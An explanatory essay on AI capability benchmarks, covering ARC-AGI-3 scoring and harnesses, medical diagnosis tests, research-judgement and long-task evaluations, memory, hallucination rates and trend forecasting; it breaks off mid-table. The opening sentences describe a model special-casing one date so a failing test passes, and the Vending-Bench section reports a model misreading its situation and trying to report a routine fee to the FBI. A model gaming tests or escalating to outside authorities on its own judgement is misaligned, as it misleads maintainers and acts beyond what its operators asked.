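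Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A model could add a special case for 29 February 2028, and the program would pass a test that used that date. A maintainer who read the change would reject it, because the calendar would crash again in 2032.

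## Working out unknown rules by trial

Someone who moves into a flat with an unlabelled heating panel has to find out what each button does by pressing it and seeing what changes. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this kind of learning with simple video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, somebody states the problem before the model starts work.

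AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series in 2019, and its first two versions use static puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People need about five minutes per task. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026.

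Some of this rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the new games, gives some evidence that models have had such practice. Testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each digit stood for, yet in its written reasoning the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. To make such preparation harder, ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 new games private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones.

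### Playing an unfamiliar game

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The legal actions depend on the game and may include five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so the player can think for as long as she likes. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and no conventions such as green for "go".

One of the public games, ls20, looks like a floor plan with a small block in a corridor. A new player might get through the first level like this:

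1. She presses a key and the block moves. A bar at the edge of the grid also gets shorter, so she probably has a limited number of moves.
2. She notices a framed box with a pattern in it and takes the block there, but nothing useful happens.
3. She sees a similar pattern in the corner of the grid, turned to a different angle, and guesses that the two have to match.
4. She tries an odd-looking tile that she had walked past. When the block touches it, the pattern in the corner turns.
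5. Once the patterns match, she takes the block back to the box, and the level ends.

In later levels, the player may also have to change the pattern's shape or colour and pick up refills before the bar runs out. By then she knows what the box is for, so she can concentrate on what is new.

Pressing keys at random would win this first level once in 355 tries. ARC Prize's rule for accepting a level was that random play should win it no more than once in 10,000 tries, though it allowed a higher rate on first levels. Even so, the best system in a trial contest in the summer of 2025 used a method fairly close to trial and error. It was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

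### The scoring rule

To separate understanding from persistence, ARC Prize counts actions. For each level that an AI system completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level that takes people 10 actions. An AI system scores 100% if it also takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. A system that finds a shortcut can score at most 115% on a level.

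The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. A system that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as people need on a level, so the slowest possible success earns 4% for that level.

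"Human actions" means the number of actions taken by the median player among those who finished the level on their first attempt. People who got stuck aren't counted, so a score of 100% is well above average human performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public and lists 342 attempts at the public games. The player finished every level in 145 of those attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

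ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one. On the forum LessWrong, momom2 calls the contrast between "100%" for people and "below 1%" for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a striking result. The criticism of the human figure is fair, but the scoring rule does not explain the low AI scores at launch. When ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median, scores rose by only about half a percentage point.

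### From 0.51% to 100%

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games. The public can't see these, but ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. A second harness, called a provider adapter, uses the company's own software to preserve the model's reasoning between actions and to summarise long histories.

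| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This is stronger evidence than the 99.9% score, because the cap on level scores hides most of any advantage over people.

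TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models ran in different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score still rose eightfold in less than two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the newer model was much better at these games even without the adapter.

Models that do well on the static puzzles can still do poorly on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. ARC Prize's results table lists one score per model but not the harness used, so part of the gap may be due to how these models kept track of the game.

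Entrants in the yearly contest must publish their solutions and run their systems on limited hardware without internet access, which rules out the leading commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

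### What made the difference

Memory within a game is part of the answer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in the official harness and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still read its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh every turn.

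The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record had room for only about 42 grids. A player on a later level could easily have lost the moves that revealed what a tile does.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With no change to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The score was still below the company's estimate of 48% for the average tester.

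GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that memory matters more than extra thought:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

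More reasoning effort lowered the cost because the model needed fewer actions and therefore fewer calls. TNW points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

The record-setting 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human testers cost less than $20 per game. ARC Prize paid the testers roughly $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

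Many of the best systems also write the game's rules as a program. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that has the model do this in two steps. First the model decides which coloured cells form objects and which of their properties matter. Then it writes code that predicts how each action changes the objects.

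In ls20, for example, the code might turn the pattern by 90 degrees whenever the block touches the odd tile. The agent can run the program on every move so far and compare its predictions with the recorded grids. If the program predicts a turn where none occurred, the rule is wrong or incomplete. Once the program matches the record, the agent can use it to simulate thousands of routes and then play only the best one. The simulated moves don't affect the score, which counts only real moves. ARC-AGI-3 games follow exact rules, so a correct program can predict a hundred moves ahead without error, whereas errors add up when a robot plans with a world model.

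Schema scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat generous because the researchers used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game with a score below 80, then kept the better result. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a similar gain for an agent that writes and tests programs and keeps notes from level to level. The agent scored 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the same model scored 13.3% in the official harness.

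Newer models need less of this help. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared several ways of using such programs and also tested letting the model reason directly. With the newest models, every version scored at least 98.68% on the public games, though writing a program still reduced the number of actions the GPT-6.2 models needed. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra worked out compact logical rules for each game and made up its own shorthand to track objects and plan moves. It did on its own at least part of what earlier models needed a harness to do.

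The best evidence about weaker models comes from *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), which describes a contest entry built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of actions, then records the outcome in files that list confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Recording the rejected guesses matters because an agent that forgets them may use up actions testing them again.

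Frieder compressed the model to run on a single graphics card, and the system had nine hours to play. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, and a related system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component. Similarly, preserving reasoning tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, but getting close to 100% required a better model or a more elaborate harness.

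### Is a harness part of the system's ability?

The news site The Decoder reported at the launch that Chollet argues a true AGI would not need special help, because ordinary people can beat the games without instructions or tools. ARC Prize worries that a score achieved with a custom harness measures the ingenuity of whoever built the harness. To show how little a public score can mean, it released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

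In an experiment before the launch, researchers built harnesses using three public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games.

One participant in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, an online discussion of an early harness, replied that ARC Prize didn't need to bar harnesses, because a hidden test set would reveal any that fit only the public games. The 2026 contest was roughly such a test, and the winner scored 72.56% on hidden games. ARC Prize's conclusion was therefore too pessimistic about new games of the same kind. The contest is not evidence that these systems could learn something very different, such as how unfamiliar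 laboratory equipment works.

The provider adapter is much harder to dismiss as outside help. It contains no hints about the games, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Human testers also remembered what they had just been thinking. The score with the adapter is therefore the better measure of what a product can do.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended the standard harness as a way to compare models fairly, without any company's special settings. But the harness lowers some models' scores more than others. Gemini 4 Argon scored 48 points lower with it than with the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra 30 points lower and Claude Fable 5.2 only 16. The harness passes on only the notes that a model decides to write, so scores partly reflect how well the model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but a different one from working out rules.

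### Tidy grids and messier settings

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games require the same things as real tasks, such as forming and testing hypotheses and recovering from wrong assumptions. The heating panel does too, but it is harder to learn from. A button may take an hour to have any effect, and if the flat gets warmer, the sun may be the cause. In the games, every effect appears at once and the same moves always have the same result, so one observation can answer a question that would take days to answer with the panel.

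The input is also tidy, because models receive each grid as text with an exact value for every cell. They don't have to examine real images closely, which many of them do poorly, but they still have to recognise that certain cells form a block or a wall. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that this kind of perception, more than planning, determines success on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize disagrees because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same text once it had a good harness. That result shows that models can read the grids in those games, but perception could still be the main difficulty in others.

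The same leading models do far worse when they have to act in a simulated physical world. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tested eight agents, and the strongest three ran GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Together, these three succeeded in 38% of attempts at moving objects from place to place, their best type of task, and 11% of attempts at using tools, their worst. In 14 of the 22 groups of tests, each of the three solved fewer than half of the tests.

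These failures show that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is a poor guide to performance in settings that also require control of movement. They don't show that the agents were bad at discovering rules, because an agent may know exactly how a hammer works and still fail to control a robot's arm well enough to use it.

Commercial video games lie between ARC-AGI-3 and the physical world. OpenAI describes a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The player fights a series of monsters and chooses new cards between fights, and a poor early choice can lose the game much later. The task was messier than ls20 because the model, which played through Codex, had to deal with chance as well as long-term strategy.

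However, a player has much less to discover in *Slay the Spire 2* than in ARC-AGI-3. The cards have their effects printed on them, and the original *Slay the Spire* had been out for years, so a model could learn from plenty of strategy guides. The win was also a single demonstration, with no stated number of attempts and no comparison with new players. GPT-5.6 Sol won the game but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. This is a further sign that the harness held the model back, but written rules and familiar strategy could also account for much of the difference.

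Both kinds of game test learning within a single playthrough, but not whether an agent remembers what it has learned and gets better at the next game. *Continual-ARC* (2026) found that practice saved Kimi K3.1 Pro some effort on games it had already seen but none on new ones.

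## Open-ended problems that need judgement, memory and learning

A player of the game ls20 finds out within a few moves whether she was right about a tile. The new manager of a failing firm may cut prices in March and still not know by autumn whether that was wise. If sales have risen, the cause could be the price cut or the closure of a rival shop in June, and the manager can't rerun the summer at the old prices to find out which.

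### Running a simulated town

Psychologists, many of them in Germany, have studied problems like the manager's since the 1970s under the name complex problem solving. Dietrich Dörner and Joachim Funke describe the main features in *Complex Problem Solving: What It Is and What It Is Not* (2017). The solver faces many variables that affect one another, can't see all of them, and has conflicting goals. The situation keeps changing while she thinks.

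In the best-known experiment, *Lohhausen* (Dörner and colleagues, 1983), 48 people each served as mayor of a small simulated town for ten simulated years. A computer model linked about 2,000 variables, including the output of the town's watch factory and how content the residents were. The mayors could change almost anything, but they had to ask the experimenter for each piece of information. Their only instruction was to look after the town's wellbeing, so they had to decide what that meant.

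Some mayors left the town prosperous and others ruined it. The successful ones asked more often why something had happened and checked their guesses, while the unsuccessful ones tended to trust their first explanation and jump from one subject to the next. Intelligence tests barely predicted who would do well, which is a reason to doubt that an AI system could manage a town just because it is good at mathematics. Later research found a stronger link. Matthias Stadler and colleagues combined the studies in *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (2015) and calculated an average correlation of about 0.43, which leaves over 80% of the variation between people unexplained.

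A much simpler simulation shows why change over time is so confusing. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) had people run a sugar factory by choosing the size of the workforce each turn. The aim was to hold output at 9,000 tonnes, and the participants didn't know the rule:

new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

Output is in thousands of tonnes and the workforce in hundreds. A workforce of 900 will keep output steady at 9,000 tonnes, since twice the workforce minus the previous output is 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. But a manager who starts from 6,000 tonnes and hires 900 people gets about 12,000 tonnes, then 6,000, then 12,000 again, and may well blame the workers. With practice, people got better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked.

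A system that can write the rules of ls20 as a program would probably find the sugar formula quickly. Lohhausen would be harder because it has no exact goal and far too many variables to test one at a time. Few if any researchers have put current models in charge of such a town and compared them with people. AI papers use the phrase "complex problem solving", but *Knowledge Augmented Complex Problem Solving with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they mostly study mathematics with definite answers. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the psychologists' meaning. It treats problem solving as steering through a series of uncertain states, and does not count a convincing explanation or a lucky right answer as success. Each available experiment tests only part of this kind of problem solving.

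### Gathering information before deciding

A doctor with a new patient has to choose what to find out, in what order, and when to stop. Microsoft tested its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) on this task in a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test.

Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. One describes a 29-year-old woman admitted to hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, which antibiotics have not helped. The solver can ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals only what the solver asks for. If the solver orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result,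 because "not available" would hint that the test was a waste of time. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the software adds up the price of the tests.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth vetoes poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

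EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The panel may matter less than it seems. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model alone got 78.6% of the hard cases right and ordered an estimated $7,850 of care per case. MAI-DxO, using o3, got 79.9% right at $2,397 per case. The model already diagnosed well on its own, and the panel mainly reduced the cost of the care it ordered.

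These leads are large, but the doctors were at a disadvantage because they worked alone, whereas a hospital doctor with a baffling patient would call a specialist. Some of the hard cases are also so rare that few generalists will ever have seen one, such as a newborn whose low blood sugar came from a tumour. The journal's cases have been public for up to nine years, so some may have been in a model's training data. The emergency cases are therefore the fairer comparison.

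The simulation also makes the interview too easy. The gatekeeper answers every clear question promptly and in clinical language, while a real patient may forget to mention a medication or be too embarrassed to mention a symptom. And every journal case ended in a diagnosis worth publishing, so the cases can't be used to measure how often the system would order a biopsy for someone with nothing seriously wrong.

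In another 2026 study, which used emergency patients' histories, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked only from text, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), while doctors also use images, sounds and the patient's manner. Its 12-point lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's 33 on emergency cases, though the two studies differ too much to compare closely. Microsoft plans to have real patients talk to MAI-DxO at a Boston hospital, which would be a much better test, but EconoTimes reports no start date.

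### Judging proposals without a marking key

Doctors often eventually find out what was wrong with a patient, so a test of diagnosis can have an answer key. There is no such key for research proposals, because nobody carries out the rejected ones.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead uses the opinions of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals for AI safety experiments for each research question. Four researchers scored the proposals for a question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. For each pair, a model has to identify the proposal the researchers preferred.

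Before discussion, researchers themselves matched each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Discussion and the confidence filter raised this to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it to 77%. Baig and colleagues estimated the 77% by taking a score for each proposal from researchers who had not been in the same discussion, so it is not quite the score one person would get on the test. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

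Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. This could be luck, because guessing on only 92 pairs would score at least that well about one time in thirty, and many models were tested. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did much better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If both figures come from the same run, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how closely each answer follows the question, when a proposal can follow its question exactly and still not be worth doing. A consistent bias like this may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement, but 18 pairs is a very small sample.

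A commenter in the *TASTE* discussion on LessWrong objects that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and could not search the web. More time might widen or close the gap.

The researchers could also be wrong, in which case a model that spotted a good but unfashionable idea would lose marks for it. *TastyBench* avoids relying on opinions by asking models to predict how quickly papers gain citations. Models did badly at that too, but *TastyBench* cautions that citations may be a poor measure of a paper's worth. On present evidence, models are worse than experts at predicting what other experts will like, but it is unclear how much worse they are at recognising good research.

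### Long stretches of work

Running a business takes hundreds of small judgements, and each has to fit the earlier ones. *Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025) tests this by having a model run a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and has to pay a daily fee, order stock by email and set prices, none of which is difficult.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Models sometimes assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock, and never recovered. One tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These models are very old now, and one person is too few for a reliable human baseline. Still, the experiment shows why average profit is not enough to judge a model by, since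 an owner with only one business cares a great deal about the worst run.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks based on their own jobs, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a company makes chips from an old version of a public design. The agent has to find out which later bug fixes affect those chips, investigate a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, get the result past a security review, and write a notice for customers. If it misses a fix in the first assignment, the error can reappear in the notice.

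The best of 17 systems was Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code. It could revise each failed assignment once, after feedback on roughly what was wrong, and completed 47.7% of all assignments. An agent that fails an assignment twice can't go on to the next, and everything it doesn't reach counts as failed:

| Assignment | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Pass rate among those that reached it |
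|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| Second | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| Third | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| Fourth | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| Fifth | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The agent finished only 28 tasks because its failures added up over successive assignments. The last column shows no sign that it did worse as the work went on. But the tasks that reached the fifth assignment were probably ones that suited the agent, which would hide some decline.

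An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and missing one means failure. The language model that marks the work agreed with human markers on 96.9% of individual requirements. If it wrongly rejected 3.1% of correct items, independently of one another, a flawless piece of work would fail more than half the time. The true effect is probably smaller, since some of the disagreements must be wrong passes and mistakes tend to cluster, but the 47.7% could still be noticeably too low. No professionals took the exam, so it is also unclear what a good employee would score.

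The harness mattered a lot. The same six models completed an average of 28% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw.

### Where an agent keeps its experience

A new employee who learns on Monday that a client hates phone calls will usually remember it on Friday. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so it needs another way to retain such details.

The simplest form of memory is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Everything in the window can influence the next answer. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, and an employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would fill it in less than eight weeks.

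Once the window is full, the harness has to summarise the history, save notes or search old records, and each method can lose information. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, repeated summaries could drop details such as why an earlier repair had failed. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the model can now keep notes across windows and search earlier ones. Better record-keeping can greatly improve results, as the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 showed. However, searching old records works only if something prompts the agent to look. An agent arranging a meeting may never search for a problem with phone calls if nothing suggests there is one.

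Developers can also train the model further on its own experience, which changes the weights. This is closer to what practice does for a person, and it could store skills that are hard to put into words, like those of the people who ran the sugar factory well but couldn't explain how. But new training can overwrite old knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts that researchers described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Learning each customer's business this way would also require separate weights for each customer, whereas one set can otherwise serve millions, and the developer would have to check every version for new faults.

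### Do agents get better at a job?

Most tests can't answer this, because they treat every task as a fresh start, as *The Agent's First Day* (2026) points out. A high score late in a job isn't evidence of learning either, since a strong model may have been able to do the work from the beginning. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its earlier experience and once without, and calculated:

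gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

In one of the six jobs, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 lookups per question and scores higher for making fewer. A sensible analyst would learn the quirks in the first few questions and then work much faster. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

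These are some of the average gains across all six jobs:

| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | full history in the context window | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises long histories | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | its own notes | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which saves and retrieves facts automatically | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | full history in the context window | 20.1% |
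| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | its own notes | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than special memory systems. The full history did beat notes and ACE, which was also the most expensive system, but Mem0 did as well as the full history. The jobs were also short, with at most 90 problems each. The history of a year-long job would not fit in the context window.

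The averages combine very different results from different jobs. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain in sales forecasting and 44% on the database. The top-ranked system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, learned almost nothing about its poker opponents or about what connected a series of medical studies. Systems commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback that their answers were wrong, much as the less successful mayors of Lohhausen did.

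Agents can therefore learn on the job, but in mid-2026 they did so inconsistently. How they compare with new employees is unknown, because no people took the test and the maximum score may be impossible to achieve. The tested models also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. Newer results show that Kimi K3.1 Pro became more efficient at games it had already played but not at new ones, which suggests that at least some later models still have trouble applying what they learn to new tasks.

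### Knowing what one does not know

An agent that keeps a wrong belief has failed to notice that it might be wrong. Noticing this is part of metacognition, and it matters most where nobody is checking the answers. Artificial Analysis measures one simple form of it with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions that models may decline to answer, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it fails to answer correctly, including those it declines.

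In autumn 2026 the rates for leading models were very different:

| Model and reasoning effort | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

Artificial Analysis also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort, so the setting may matter as well as the model.

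A model can have a low rate and still know little. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. The company therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But models with similar net scores can differ in how often the answers they give are wrong, which matters to users. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses at 59% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and guesses at 4% of the rest. Their net scores are 52 and 48, but about one in five of the first model's answers is wrong, compared with one in 26 of the second's.

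Models have improved at this. When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44. It is hard to say how people would do, because nobody is an expert in all of the test's 40-plus topics and people also bluff.

In open-ended work, it is often better to ask than to decline. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps in its instructions itself and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. A good assistant does this, but the claim comes from the company selling the model. A model's self-knowledge is easiest to test on factual questions, because each has a recorded answer that the model either knows or doesn't. But a manager who cut prices in March and saw sales rise has to judge how confident to be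 about the cause, with no recorded answer to check against.

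## Forecasting which tasks come next

A supermarket deciding in December 2026 how to count its tins in 2028 needs a forecast, because a new model can make today's scores obsolete within months. A forecaster can extend a trend, ask whether developers have what they need to train a model for the task, or poll experts.

Extending a trend does not require a theory of why AI is improving, which is an advantage because such theories can be wrong. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. In November 2026, however, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold a year, so extending the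 trend would have given an accurate forecast so far.

But a trend needs several scores on the same test, and the answer can depend heavily on which scores the forecaster picks.

### A trend worked by hand

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they can't go above 100%. Forecasters often convert them to log-odds first. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For a score p:

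log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 90%, which makes sense because both cut errors to a small fraction of what they were. At the low end, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and over three times as big as going from 10% to 12%. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his early forecasts were too low partly because he didn't fully appreciate this.

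Guo and colleagues give these scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense, their test of what people infer from pictures and videos:

| | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | −0.85 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31.2% | −0.79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | −0.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 0.14 |
| People | 93.1% | 2.60 |

The log-odds rose by 0.99 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Reaching the human score would take another 2.46, or about 2.5 more steps of the same size. ARC Prize's results for the two models date from July and September 2026, less than two months apart. At that pace, AI would match people on this test in early 2027.

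If we compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol instead, the increase in log-odds is less than 0.06. With 3.39 remaining, OpenAI would have to repeat that step about 60 times, which would take ten years if each step also took two months. Both forecasts use the same test, company and starting point.

The second forecast is mostly noise. Both Sol scores have margins of error of more than three points, so the true difference between them could range from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 6. A 6-point rise would have to repeat about 12 times to reach the human score, and a falling score would never reach it.

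The first forecast has a different problem, because it switches from one line of models to another. Some of the gain may come from Astra being a different product rather than from two months of progress. Staying with Sol and including GPT-6.1 gives a rise of 0.71 over two releases. At that average rate, closing the gap would take about eight more releases.

A forecast of what AI can do would naturally compare the best system available at each date, whoever made it. In July, Claude Fable 5, which other researchers had already tested that month, was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with a score of 34.5%. Starting from that score, the remaining gap is 3.1 steps, or about six months. But two dates can't show whether the pace is steady, and the next result was less impressive. Gemini 4 Argon reached 55.4% in the autumn, statistically tied with GPT-6 Astra.

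Even a well-chosen trend line assumes that models will learn to answer the remaining questions as readily as they did the earlier ones, but some may prove harder. When Guo and colleagues gave models tools for enlarging and measuring pictures, most kinds of error became less common, but errors about depth did not.

### From 27 hours to the end of 2028

METR's trend has many more points, so it suffers less from this problem. About 25 months separate its November 2026 update from the end of 2028, which is enough time for seven doublings at 3.6 months each:

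27 hours × 2⁷ = 3,456 hours

That is 86 forty-hour weeks, or nearly two years of work. Small changes in the doubling time make a big difference to the result:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
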